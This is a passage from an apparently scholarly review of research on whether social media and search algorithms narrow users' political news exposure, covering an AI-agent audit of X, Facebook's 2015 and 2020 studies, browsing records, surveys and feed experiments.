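AI agents can react to what a feed offers them, unlike bots that act at random or copy an old history. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. The language model GPT-4o controlled the accounts in the role of 14 invented people, with 80 accounts for each. It was given a description of each person's age, gender, race, education, home and politics. For every post, the model decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

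Each account spent half its sessions on the algorithmic "For You" feed and half on the "Following" feed, a chronological feed. The researchers compared how common each type of post was in the two:

amplification = (share in For You ÷ share in Following − 1) × 100%

Right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the Following feed and were amplified by 23%, to about 18.4%. Left-leaning posts made up 6.5% and showed no clear change. Toxic posts rose by 39%, from a base of only 3.9%.

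Morosini and colleagues found that the For You feed amplified right-leaning posts, relative to the chronological feed, by 22% for left-leaning users and 25% for right-leaning users. It had no clear effect on left-leaning posts for left-leaning users and reduced them by 17% for right-leaning users. Left-leaning users therefore saw more from the other side and right-leaning users saw less, whereas a filter bubble would have amplified each group's own side. Much of the extra right-leaning content that left-leaning users saw may have been unpleasant, since toxic posts rose by 80% for them and showed no clear change for right-leaning users.

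As with Facebook's two feeds, the comparison can't isolate the effect of ranking, because For You also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. X also influenced the Following feed, since the agents had chosen whom to follow from a page of accounts that X suggested.

Using agents also let the researchers change the birth date, the gender suggested by the display name, or the location of some accounts while the model kept simulating the same person, which would be nearly impossible with real people. Averaged over all 14 people, none of these changes had a statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests. For individual people, 26 of 252 effects were statistically significant, about twice as many as expected by chance, but the directions varied. For example, an older birth date might bring one person more political posts and another fewer. The researchers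 treat these individual results as exploratory because each group had only 20 accounts.

This second test only requires GPT-4o to behave the same way on both sides of each comparison, and realistically enough for X to personalise the feed. The amplification figures depend more on realism, because what an agent likes affects what it sees next. The instructions told each agent to interact with at least one post in every five, and many people interact with far fewer. The 1,120 accounts also represent only 14 kinds of user, all of them new to X and active in the weeks around an election.

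## Records of what real users were shown

Test accounts, even those run by a language model, only simulate people, so researchers need records of a real person's inventory, exposure and engagement to measure how a recommender changes that person's range of views. Platforms keep such records but rarely let outsiders use them. The two largest studies of this kind used Facebook's own data.

### From friends to feed to clicks

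The first study, *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015), tracked news articles through the site from July 2014 to January 2015. The sample was 10.1 million American users who had stated their political ideology in their profiles. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic all worked for Facebook, which also funded the research.

Software separated hard news, such as politics and world affairs, from soft news, such as sport and travel. The researchers kept 226,000 hard-news articles that at least 20 of these users had shared, and scored each by the average ideology of the people who shared it. An article was cross-cutting for a liberal if mainly conservatives shared it. These scores describe an article's audience and only indirectly its content.

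The table shows how much of a user's hard news was cross-cutting at each step.

| Hard news | Cross-cutting share for liberals | Cross-cutting share for conservatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by the user's friends | 24% | 35% |
| Shown in the user's feed | about 23% | about 34% |
| Clicked on by the user | about 21% | about 30% |

The top two rows are the researchers' own estimates. The other two apply the losses they reported to the friends' shares, treating neutral articles like like-minded ones. Compared with a like-minded article, a cross-cutting article shared by a friend was 8% less likely to appear in a liberal's feed and 5% less likely to appear in a conservative's. Once it appeared, liberals were 6% less likely to click on it and conservatives 17% less likely. (A summary that *Science* printed with the paper gives 15% for ranking and 70%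 for clicking, which doesn't match the paper's own results.)

Nearly all the loss for liberals came from having friends who shared little conservative news, while for conservatives, what their friends shared and what they clicked each accounted for a large part. Ranking accounted for only about one percentage point of the loss in either group.

Bakshy and colleagues concluded that, among the people they studied, individual choices limited exposure to challenging content more than algorithms did. Their figures support this for conservatives but not for liberals, who lost slightly more of this content to ranking (8%) than to their choices about what to click (6%).

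### Can the steps be separated?

The comparison between choices and algorithms drew immediate criticism. Christian Sandvig objected in the Social Media Collective's *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study* (2015) that users choose from what the ranking has already let through, so the two can't be traded off against each other. He likened the study to comparing the dangers of smoking and coal mining by studying coal miners who smoke.

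A hypothetical example shows how the effect of ranking can be mistaken for a reader's own choice. Suppose a woman's friends share 100 cross-cutting articles, and she would click on 10 of them if she saw them all. The ranking hides 8 of the 100, cutting her cross-cutting exposure by 8%. If she would have ignored those 8, she still reads 10 articles. If she would have clicked on them, she reads only 2. In the second case, she clicks on 2 of the 92 articles she sees, so she appears uninterested in the other side, even though the ranking hid most of the articles she would have read.

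Facebook's ranking at the time also took account of how often a user had clicked on links to particular websites, so some of the loss that the study attributed to ranking may have started with users' own clicks.

Both Facebook's algorithm and users' own behaviour affect which of their friends' posts they see. Friends in the study shared hard news with users about 3.8 billion times, but the article appeared on the user's screen in only 903 million of those cases, or 24%. How often people opened Facebook and how far they scrolled must explain some of this gap. Algorithms also partly determine who users' friends are, because Facebook suggests people to befriend. Messing later acknowledged in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that the emphasis on individual choice had ignored this.

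These objections make it very hard to say how much of the narrowing Facebook caused. They cast much less doubt on the simpler finding that the feed showed somewhat fewer of the cross-cutting articles friends had shared.

Sandvig also pointed out that only 9% of Facebook users gave a political affiliation in their profile and that the researchers could interpret fewer than half of those, so the sample was about 4% of users. In a follow-up post, *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), Bakshy and colleagues gave a figure of 25%, but counted only active American adults. Men and frequent users were more likely to state an ideology. In a preliminary analysis, people in the sample with weaker affiliations had more cross-cutting news at every step, so the average user's news may have been more mixed than the figures in the table.

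### Facebook in 2020

The second study, *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023), covered far more people. For the 2020 US election, Meta's researchers and outside academics used aggregated data from 208 million American users to compare the inventory of political news with what users saw and what they engaged with. Unlike the earlier study, it included posts from pages and groups as well as from friends.

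The researchers used the segregation index, which rises as liberals and conservatives see less of the same material. Segregation was high in the inventory, higher in what people saw, and higher still in what they engaged with. A substantial part of the news had an almost entirely conservative audience, and that part included most of the stories that Meta's fact-checkers had rated false. They found no liberal equivalent.

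In a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), Messing, by then at New York University, disputed that the rise in segregation from inventory to exposure was evidence of a filter bubble. The rise appears to be direct evidence because ranking turns inventory into exposure. But he pointed out that González-Bailón and colleagues had calculated the index in two ways, scoring either each website as a whole or each article separately. When they scored whole websites, segregation rose from inventory to exposure. When they scored articles, segregation was already much higher in the inventory, and ranking made no meaningful difference.

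### Why outlets and articles give different answers

In a hypothetical example, every liberal and every conservative has an inventory of 100 items. Forty come from a news site that only the user's own side reads, 40 are YouTube videos that only their own side shares, and 20 are news agency reports that everyone gets. The feed has room for 50 items, and the ranking happens to favour news sites over YouTube.

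| | Inventory | Feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Articles from the own side's news site | 40 | 32 |
| YouTube videos from the own side | 40 | 8 |
| Agency reports that everyone gets | 20 | 10 |
| Segregation index, scoring outlets | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Segregation index, scoring articles and videos | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In this example, the index is the share of items that count as belonging to one side. Liberals and conservatives watch completely different videos, but scoring by outlet treats those videos as common ground because both groups use YouTube. When the ranking replaces videos with articles from partisan sites, the share of each person's items that are exclusive to their own side stays at 80%, but scoring by outlet makes common ground appear to shrink.

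Messing suggests several reasons why Facebook's ranking might have favoured less mixed sites, but he has no data to test them. For instance, Facebook's own videos load faster than YouTube's, and the company may have demoted some partisan videos as misinformation or spam. His preference for scoring articles rather than whole outlets doesn't depend on these explanations. González-Bailón and colleagues themselves warned that scoring whole outlets probably understates segregation.

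*Curation Bubbles* (Green, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) supports that warning, arguing that outlet scores can make a mixed audience look moderate. On social media, people pick individual stories from many outlets and share them with followers who mostly think alike. The paper found this pattern in what 1.6 million American accounts shared on Twitter in 2017 and 2018, and in sharing and exposure on Facebook from 2017 to 2021. Lazer co-authored both this paper and the 2020 election study.

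### The authors' answer

In a response printed with the letter, González-Bailón and Lazer defended their claim with results for particular kinds of posts. Even when they scored articles individually, ranking increased segregation for posts by users and pages. Messing had called these effects "traces", but they considered them substantial as well as statistically significant. Ranking greatly reduced segregation for posts in groups, a difference they couldn't explain.

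They also said that Messing had overlooked another measure: how much articles cluster at the liberal and conservative ends of the scale instead of in the middle. This clustering increased after ranking, particularly on the right, whether they scored outlets or articles.

The two sides also disagree about the most politically active users. González-Bailón and Lazer reported that ranking increased article-level segregation for this group during most of the period. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, a longer version of Messing's argument, quotes the original paper's statement that the trend for these users "is only clear for domain-level data", meaning data on whole websites.

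Messing is right that ranking did not meaningfully increase segregation on Facebook as a whole, since the article-level figures are the ones needed to judge that. But González-Bailón and Lazer are right that this average combines two opposite effects. Ranking may well have made the feed more segregated for someone who mostly sees posts from friends and pages, and may have made it less segregated for someone active in groups. The result for friends' posts also fits the 2015 study, which left out pages and groups, scored single articles and found a small loss of cross-cutting news.

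Messing supported his case with one of the 2020 Facebook experiments, in which a chronological feed contained more like-minded political content than the ranked one. González-Bailón and Lazer replied that an experiment on about 23,000 people wasn't designed to measure segregation across the whole platform.

Ranking can also change exposure without changing the segregation index, which depends on the gap between liberals and conservatives and can stay the same when both groups move in the same direction. Messing reads the 2020 data as showing that the feed gave both groups a more liberal mix of posts than their inventories contained, so conservatives saw more of the other side and liberals saw less. Messing suspects that conservative posts more often broke Facebook's rules or came close to doing so, and that the company removed or demoted them. If so, some of the conservative material that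 liberals did not see was misinformation.

### Scoring the text itself

Audience scores can also exaggerate segregation when applied to single articles. If a liberal site and a conservative site publish the same news agency report, the index counts it as two articles with separate audiences, even though both audiences read the same text.

Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, avoided this by scoring articles by their content. They trained a language model on 3,033 articles that human raters had placed on a scale from very left-wing to very right-wing. They applied it to about a million articles on politics and public affairs that around 100 American outlets published in 2019. For articles not used in training, its scores correlated at 0.71 with the raters' scores.

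About 70% of the variation in articles' slant was within outlets and 30% was between them. In 2019, for example, *The New York Times* published columns by both the left-wing Paul Krugman and the right-wing Bret Stephens. On Facebook, the gap in slant between the average article Republicans clicked on and the average article Democrats clicked on was 89% as large as the gap between a typical *New York Times* article and a typical Fox News article. The gap between Republicans and Democrats was 53% larger than it would have been if every article had been given its outlet's average score.

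The articles shown in people's feeds accounted for 83% of the gap, so people's choices of which to click added fairly little. This makes the 2015 emphasis on users' clicks look less convincing, but ranking isn't solely responsible, since what appears in a feed also depends on the friends and pages people choose. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that if feeds had reflected only what friends shared, the gap in exposure would still have been at least 60% as large. Pages, groups and ranking together therefore account for at most 40% of that gap, and the data can't separate their effects.

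All these results concern the mix within political news, so they can't show whether other content crowds out political news. In an article in Noema, Zeynep Tufekci wrote that in August 2014 her Facebook feed was full of people pouring ice water over themselves for charity. Many of her friends were posting about the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, after a police shooting, but she saw those posts only on Twitter. A cross-cutting share does not measure this kind of loss.

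Politics is also a fairly small part of what people sign up for. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected the lists of pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed, and analysed posts made between 2012 and 2023 in a sample of those pages and groups. About 18% of the content was political, with more for older people than for younger ones. These figures describe part of the users' inventory, not what the feed selected from it.

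The Facebook data are also getting old. Since 2020, the company has added many posts to users' feeds from accounts they don't follow. The inventory of those posts doesn't depend on the user's friends, pages and groups, so the earlier results may not apply to the current feed.

### What people open in their browsers

Unlike a platform's own data, web browser records cover many sites. But they usually list only the pages a person opened, so they measure engagement rather than exposure.

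Flaxman and colleagues used records of this kind from March to May 2013. They linked social media and search both to greater distance between readers and to more reading from the opposing side. People read more from the opposing side because social media and search bring them to more outlets than the few they tend to use when they go directly to a news site.

The greater distance between readers appeared mostly in opinion pieces. For ordinary reporting, the typical distance between two readers was 0.11 for direct visits and 0.12 for both social media and search. On the same scale, ABC News and Fox News are 0.11 apart. Google News, which personalised its selection, had the lowest distance, 0.07.

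Social media and search also accounted for only a small part of what people read. These readers went directly to news sites for 79% of the reporting and 67% of the opinion pieces they opened. Only about one in 300 clicks on links posted on Facebook led to a substantive news article. Most people read narrowly with or without an algorithm, since 78% got most of their news from a single publication. Outside the political centre, less than 5% of what readers opened came from the opposing side. These habits probably narrowed people's reading more than social media or search did.

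The data can't show why search had the largest distances for opinion pieces. Google might have personalised the results, or people might have clicked on familiar names in identical lists. They might also have used different search terms, with conservatives typing "obamacare" and liberals "health care reform". The researchers would have needed the results pages to tell these explanations apart, but didn't have them.

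It is also hard to say what would have happened without these services. Flaxman and colleagues ask whether to compare against a world without social media or against one person who doesn't use it. In either case, someone who reads an article through Facebook might otherwise have read something similar elsewhere, or nothing at all.

The sample was also limited to users of an Internet Explorer toolbar who had agreed to share their data. Of 1.2 million such users, only about 50,000, or 4%, had read at least ten news articles and two opinion pieces in the three months. The "social" category also included links opened from web-based email.

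Flaxman and colleagues scored the slant of outlets, not articles, and doubted that many people were seeking out liberal articles on conservative sites or the reverse. Braghieri and colleagues tested this with browsing data from another panel. When people went directly to a news site, Democrats and Republicans read articles of almost the same slant within each outlet, so outlet scores worked well. When people arrived through social media, the articles the two groups read also differed clearly in slant within outlets. Overall, visits that began on social media were only slightly more polarised than direct ones. Outlet scores would have missed part of the difference on social media, and might have made direct visits look more polarised than those from social media.

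### What Google showed people

For *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) asked survey participants to install a browser extension during the 2018 and 2020 US elections. The extension saved the first page of results each time participants searched on Google. It captured 105,327 pages from 276 people in 2018 and 227,659 pages from 459 people in 2020. The researchers also recorded which results people followed and which other websites they visited.

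Each news site has a score from −1 to 1, based on whether Democrats or Republicans had shared it on Twitter, and results near the top of the page carry more weight. The table shows the difference in score between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat.

| | 2018 | 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Results that Google showed | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results that people followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
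| All news sites that people visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

In 2020, the gap in what Google showed people was about as small as the difference between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*, while the gap in everything they visited was about the difference between Fox News and Breitbart. In both years, partisans chose more partisan news than Google had shown them.

The wording of searches helped explain the small differences in results. In 2020, strong Republicans saw slightly more right-leaning results than independents, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for what people had typed. That agrees with the audit by Hannák and colleagues, in which Google's results depended little on a user's past behaviour.

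Adjusting for wording shows whether Google treats people differently when they search for the same thing, but the wording itself also affects which results they see. Someone who always types "obamacare" gets the results for that term and may never see those for "health care reform". Robertson and colleagues would attribute this mainly to the user, but the range of results is still narrower.

After adjusting for the wording of searches, strong Republicans followed results from more right-leaning sites than independents did in both years. Strong Democrats showed no comparable lean to the left in the results they followed, although they did in their overall browsing.

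This is some of the best evidence on search, because the extension recorded what people saw during their own searches. But the study scored outlets rather than articles, so a liberal and a conservative who saw different *New York Times* articles would count as having seen the same source. It also covered only desktop computers and volunteers willing to share their browsing. And it predates Google's AI answers, in which Google chooses the sources and summarises them before the user clicks on anything.

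### What people say they see

Surveys can also cover phones, television and newspapers, and researchers can run them without a platform's permission. Richard Fletcher and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen found that people who used search engines to find news reported using more news sources than people who didn't, and were more likely to use sources from both left and right. A literature review for the Royal Society, which Fletcher and Nielsen helped to write, drew on research in Britain and several other countries. It found that search engines and social media generally lead to slightly more diverse news use, while a small minority of strong partisans choose echo chambers.

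However, people who search for news may be more interested in it, and might use more sources anyway. Researchers can adjust for interest in news, but only as well as their questions measure it. They also learn little from a list of outlets about which articles people saw. Someone who reports using both Fox News and *The New York Times* might read only conservative columnists in each.

In March and April 2025, before an election, Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu surveyed 451 Romanian Facebook users about their feeds for *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions* (2026). Participants rated how far they agreed with 32 statements, grouped under awareness of the algorithm, diversity of sources, like-minded content and repeated engagement.

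People who perceived more diverse sources also tended to report more like-minded content, with a correlation of 0.29. Opariuc-Dan and colleagues suggest that platforms may create an illusion of diversity while amplifying partisan material. This is possible, but the researchers didn't record anyone's feed, so they couldn't check whether the diversity was an illusion.

The correlation could also come from the questionnaire. All four groups of statements were positively correlated with each other, as one would expect if some people tend to agree with whatever they read. The statements about diversity also covered different things. One was about getting information from outside Facebook, which does not show what the feed contains, and another was about two or three sources dominating the feed. The sample adds to the uncertainty. The researchers recruited people through social media and direct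 contacts, two-thirds of the participants were women, and only 6.8% of those who opened the survey completed it.

Even a large, representative survey would have trouble measuring exposure. People scroll past hundreds of posts and remember few of them, and the ones they remember aren't a random sample. Suppose two people each see 20 cross-cutting posts out of 100. The first gets into an argument over three of them and reports seeing opposing views everywhere. The second scrolls past all 20 and reports seeing only like-minded posts.

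People also can't report what a feed has hidden from them. Tufekci cites a study in which 62% of participants didn't know that Facebook was leaving out some of their friends' posts. Some had been upset because they thought friends were ignoring them, when the algorithm had hidden those friends' updates.

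## Field experiments on social media feeds

A field experiment on social media changes the feed for a randomly chosen group of real users and leaves it unchanged for the rest. Random assignment means that any consistent difference between the groups should come from the change. Researchers can therefore better estimate what people would have seen or thought with a different feed, which records and surveys of the feeds they actually had can't show.

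Few researchers outside the platforms can run field experiments on social media feeds. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, point out that platforms constantly test changes on their users but rarely disclose the results, and cooperate with only a few academics. Other researchers have to work without the platform's help, for instance by paying people to change a setting or asking them to install a browser extension that rearranges posts before they appear on the screen.

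### Subscriptions to the other side's outlets

One workaround is to change what people subscribe to without changing the algorithm. For *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), the economist Ro'ee Levy recruited more than 37,000 American Facebook users in 2018. He randomly offered some users subscriptions to liberal news outlets and others subscriptions to conservative outlets. Accepting an offer added the outlet's posts to that user's inventory.

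People who subscribed to outlets from the opposing side saw more of that side's news on Facebook and visited more of its websites. But Facebook was less likely to show people posts from an outlet they had subscribed to if it was on the opposing side. This fits the strict definition of a filter bubble, though users may have contributed by ignoring the first few posts from those outlets.

Levy found that seeing the other side's news made people slightly less negative about the opposing party, but found no evidence that it changed their political opinions. The first finding concerns what political scientists call affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other. They often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 to 100.

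### Facebook and Instagram without ranking

The Meta researchers and outside academics who measured segregation on Facebook in 2020 also ran several experiments around that year's presidential election. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. One experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months.

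On Facebook, the chronological feed showed more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences than the ranked feed did. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* describes the same results as effects of ranking, which increased the shares of both like-minded and cross-cutting sources and reduced the share of mixed ones.

Ranking can increase exposure to both like-minded and cross-cutting sources. Suppose a hypothetical chronological feed has 45 posts from like-minded sources, 15 from cross-cutting sources and 40 from mixed ones, and the ranked feed has 50, 20 and 30. Ranking has replaced ten posts from mixed sources with five from like-minded sources and five from cross-cutting ones. The increase in like-minded posts alone could suggest a filter bubble, but cross-cutting exposure has also risen by a third.

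These figures cover all posts, not just political ones. For political content alone, the effect on like-minded sources was reversed, a result Messing used in his dispute over segregation. On both platforms, the chronological feed also contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, it contained less uncivil language. Someone could therefore prefer the chronological feed on Facebook because it shows users more politics, more mixed sources and fewer insults, or prefer the ranked feed out of concern about misinformation.

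Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarisation, on how far apart people were on issues, or on political knowledge. The chronological feed made people spend much less time on both platforms, so the experiment changed how much people saw as well as what they saw. If a feed becomes more political but people look at it less, the two changes may partly cancel out.

Another experiment in the project removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. This cut the proportion of political news by more than half, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. People ended up knowing less about the news, but they were no more or less polarised. A measure of left-right balance would not capture this effect on knowledge.

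### Was Facebook's ranking normal in 2020?

The result of an experiment that compares a chronological feed with a ranked one depends on how the ranking worked at the time. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected that Facebook had made emergency changes to its ranking around the 2020 election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. These changes reduced misinformation in the control group's ranked feeds. Readers might therefore conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking shows people less misinformation than a chronological feed would, although the experiment tested a temporary version of the ranking.

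Guess and colleagues stood by their results, which they had presented as specific to the algorithm and period they studied. The two positions are compatible, because random assignment makes the comparison fair for those months even if the results don't hold for others. The objection matters most for the finding about untrustworthy sources, because the emergency measures were meant to affect exposure to them. It matters less for the balance between like-minded, cross-cutting and mixed sources, though demoting false claims about the election would probably have removed more conservative posts than liberal ones.

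### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

A chronological feed changes many things at once. In another part of the 2020 project, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tried to change only the share of posts from like-minded sources (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*).

They first measured that share for everyone. Facebook's software gave each American adult on the site a score from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning), and gave pages and groups the average score of their audiences. Sources at 0.4 or below counted as liberal, those at 0.6 or above as conservative, and the rest as neither. The median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from cross-cutting ones.

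Extreme cases were less common than one might expect from the median. About one user in five got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources, but only about a third got at least a quarter from cross-cutting sources. Only 6.9% of what the median user saw was explicitly about politics. Content was classified by its source, so a conservative cousin's baby photos counted as like-minded content for a conservative user.

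From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Nyhan and colleagues had Facebook demote all content from like-minded friends, pages and groups for a randomly chosen part of a sample of 23,377 users. They used the strongest demotion that wouldn't leave some people with almost empty feeds.

| Share of content seen | Ordinary feed | Like-minded sources demoted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
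| From cross-cutting sources | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From sources that were neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

The share of content from like-minded sources fell by 17.5 percentage points. The share from cross-cutting sources rose by 7.2 points, and the share from sources that were neither rose by 10.3, nearly three-fifths of the total shift. Ranking can only order and filter the posts available to a user, and most people don't follow many cross-cutting sources.

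By the measures of variety and balance, the change was still about as large as it could be. If we treat each group's average feed as a single feed with three kinds of source, the effective number of kinds rises from 2.74 to 2.98, out of a maximum of 3. Uncivil content also fell slightly, from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw.

The treatment group saw fewer like-minded posts and more cross-cutting ones. They partly compensated by being more likely to react to, comment on or share each like-minded post they saw, and less likely to engage with each cross-cutting one. An algorithm that learned from this behaviour would tend to push the feed back towards its old mix.

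After the election, Nyhan and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity, opinions on issues and belief in false claims about the election. None differed by a statistically significant amount, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any of the eight, which would be 3 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. They also tested 272 effects on subgroups, such as people with extreme views or people who had seen mostly like-minded content before, and found no effects there either.

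Although the feed changed a lot, the political content people saw overall may have changed too little to matter. The average participant with an ordinary feed saw 267 items a day. If about 7% of these were political, as for the median user, that is about 19 items, roughly ten of them from like-minded sources. Cutting those ten by a third removes three or four political posts a day, and people also get political content from television, conversation and other websites.

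Nyhan and colleagues offer two further reasons for caution. For ethical reasons, they only reduced exposure to like-minded content, and increasing it might have a stronger effect. Most participants had also used Facebook for years, so any influence on their views might already have happened. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, Messing cites a review in which Dean Eckles and Tom Cunningham suggested that the 2020 experiments were too noisy to detect small effects that could build up over time.

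The experiment is strong evidence that seeing more balanced sources on Facebook for three months did not noticeably change how polarised existing users were. It can't show whether the earlier imbalance in their feeds had helped to polarise them.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Most American Facebook users in 2020 had never used a feed without ranking, so researchers could only test the effect of removing it. On X, they could test both adding and removing ranking, because about a quarter of active users in 2023 had chosen the chronological feed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) worked without the company. They paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

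Some participants also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts each of their two feeds would show, so the researchers could compare the two feeds for the same person at the same moment. Software then sorted the posts by political leaning and by the kind of account that wrote them. The table's two rows on political leaning separate Democrats from everyone else, while the other rows cover all participants.

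| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative share of Democrats' political posts | 5.4% | 9.3% |
| Liberal share of Republicans' and Independents' political posts | 47.6% | 45.8% |
| Posts from news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Effective number of account types | 3.8 | 3.4 |

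For Democrats, the algorithm made the feed more politically diverse. The cross-cutting share of their political posts rose by more than two-thirds, and the exposure entropy of those posts, taken together, rose from 0.30 to 0.45 bits. For Republicans and Independents, the share of liberal posts fell slightly. The algorithm therefore moved both groups towards conservative content, rather than showing each more content from its own side. The gap between the groups in the share of liberal posts shrank slightly, from 47.0 to 44.9 percentage points.

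The feed became less diverse in the types of account it showed. The researchers sorted accounts into five types: news outlets, activists, entertainment, official accounts and others. The algorithm cut news outlets' posts by 58% and gave most of the space to entertainment and activists, so the effective number of types fell from 3.8 to 3.4. Liberal and conservative outlets lost space in roughly equal proportions. In both groups, the algorithm promoted activists from the user's own side more strongly than those from the other side.

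A Democrat who switched to the algorithmic feed would thus typically see a larger share of conservative posts (though still a minority), fewer reports from news outlets of any leaning, and more campaigning by people who already agreed with them. Whether that is a broader range of views depends on whether one measures diversity by party or by type of source.

Some of the 58% may come from the comparison, since news outlets post many times a day and a chronological feed favours frequent posters.

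The tilt towards conservative posts matches what Morosini and colleagues found with AI agents on X in late 2024. It may also predate Elon Musk's purchase of the platform. Gauthier and colleagues mention an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016.

### What changed in people's opinions

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved several opinions in a conservative direction. Of those who switched, 25.2% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also more likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively (40.9% compared with 33.4%). An index combining all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Affective polarisation and party loyalty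 didn't change.

The shift in opinions came mostly from Republicans and Independents. Democrats' views barely moved, even though their cross-cutting share grew most. Conservative posts seem to have persuaded mainly people who were already open to them. The sample was too small to test the difference between the groups reliably, but it suggests that a change in cross-cutting exposure is a poor guide to a feed's political influence.

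### Why switching it off did not reverse the effect

People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change. On the same combined index, they differed from those who stayed on the algorithmic feed by 0.02 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If the algorithm makes people more conservative, one might expect removing it to make them less so.

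Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the accounts people follow while the algorithm is on. For example, a woman might follow 50 accounts, none of them run by activists. The algorithmic feed shows her posts by conservative activists she doesn't follow, and she decides to follow two of them. If she later returns to the chronological feed, it will show her everything those two accounts post. Those posts are in her inventory because of what the algorithm showed her earlier.

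The accounts participants followed are consistent with this explanation. Those who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, but not more or less likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. At the end, the researchers examined each person's chronological feed, whichever feed that person had been using. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feed than those who had stayed. Among people who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off made no significant difference to the number of these posts, because they kept following the same accounts.

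This supports the objection, made to the 2015 Facebook study, that algorithms also shape people's connections. On X, people followed some accounts because of the ranking. Using a chronological feed as a baseline has the same problem, because the feed shows what people see without ranking today, not what they would have seen if ranking had never existed.

Another possible explanation is that the people on the two feeds already differed. Those on the chronological feed in 2023 had actively chosen it, and they were older, better educated and more interested in news than other users. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured. For example, people who like to control what they see might choose the chronological feed and also react differently to political posts.

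Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism could explain why the chronological feed had no political effect on Facebook and Instagram, where participants had already used ranked feeds for years. It can explain only part of that result. Even on X, turning on the algorithm did not change affective polarisation, so turning it off had no effect on that measure to reverse.

### Angry posts and unwelcome opponents

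More cross-cutting exposure could do some good if people see their opponents' reasons, and some harm if they see mostly insults. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) examined the tone of the tweets that Twitter's ranking selected. In February 2023, they collected the top ten tweets from each of 806 American users' ranked feeds, and the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. The users then rated the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

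Ranking increased anger more than any other emotion measured. Readers saw 0.75 standard deviations more anger in the ranked political tweets than in the chronological ones. Ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents. After reading them, people felt worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own.

When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, people rated the political tweets in the ranked feed lower than those in the chronological feed. For all tweets together, they slightly preferred the ranked selection.

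This suggests that ranking shows people their opponents mainly at their angriest. But Milli and colleagues didn't report anger separately for tweets from each side, so some of the extra anger may have come from allies denouncing opponents. The audits of X and TikTok by Morosini's and Ibrahim's teams, which found extra toxic posts and attacks on Democrats, bear more directly on the claim, but neither measured how real people reacted.

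Each person in the study also rated only about twenty tweets, at a single moment. A reader can feel worse about the other party right after reading an insult and have forgotten it a week later, so these reactions don't contradict the months-long Facebook experiments, which found no lasting effect.

Milli and colleagues also tested a possible remedy, which was to re-rank each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted to see. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers could reduce hostility without increasing exposure to like-minded tweets by using it to break ties between tweets that a reader had rated equally. Twitter would have far more than twenty tweets to choose from,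 so it might find civil opponents whom people were happy to read.

### Posts that clash with people's values

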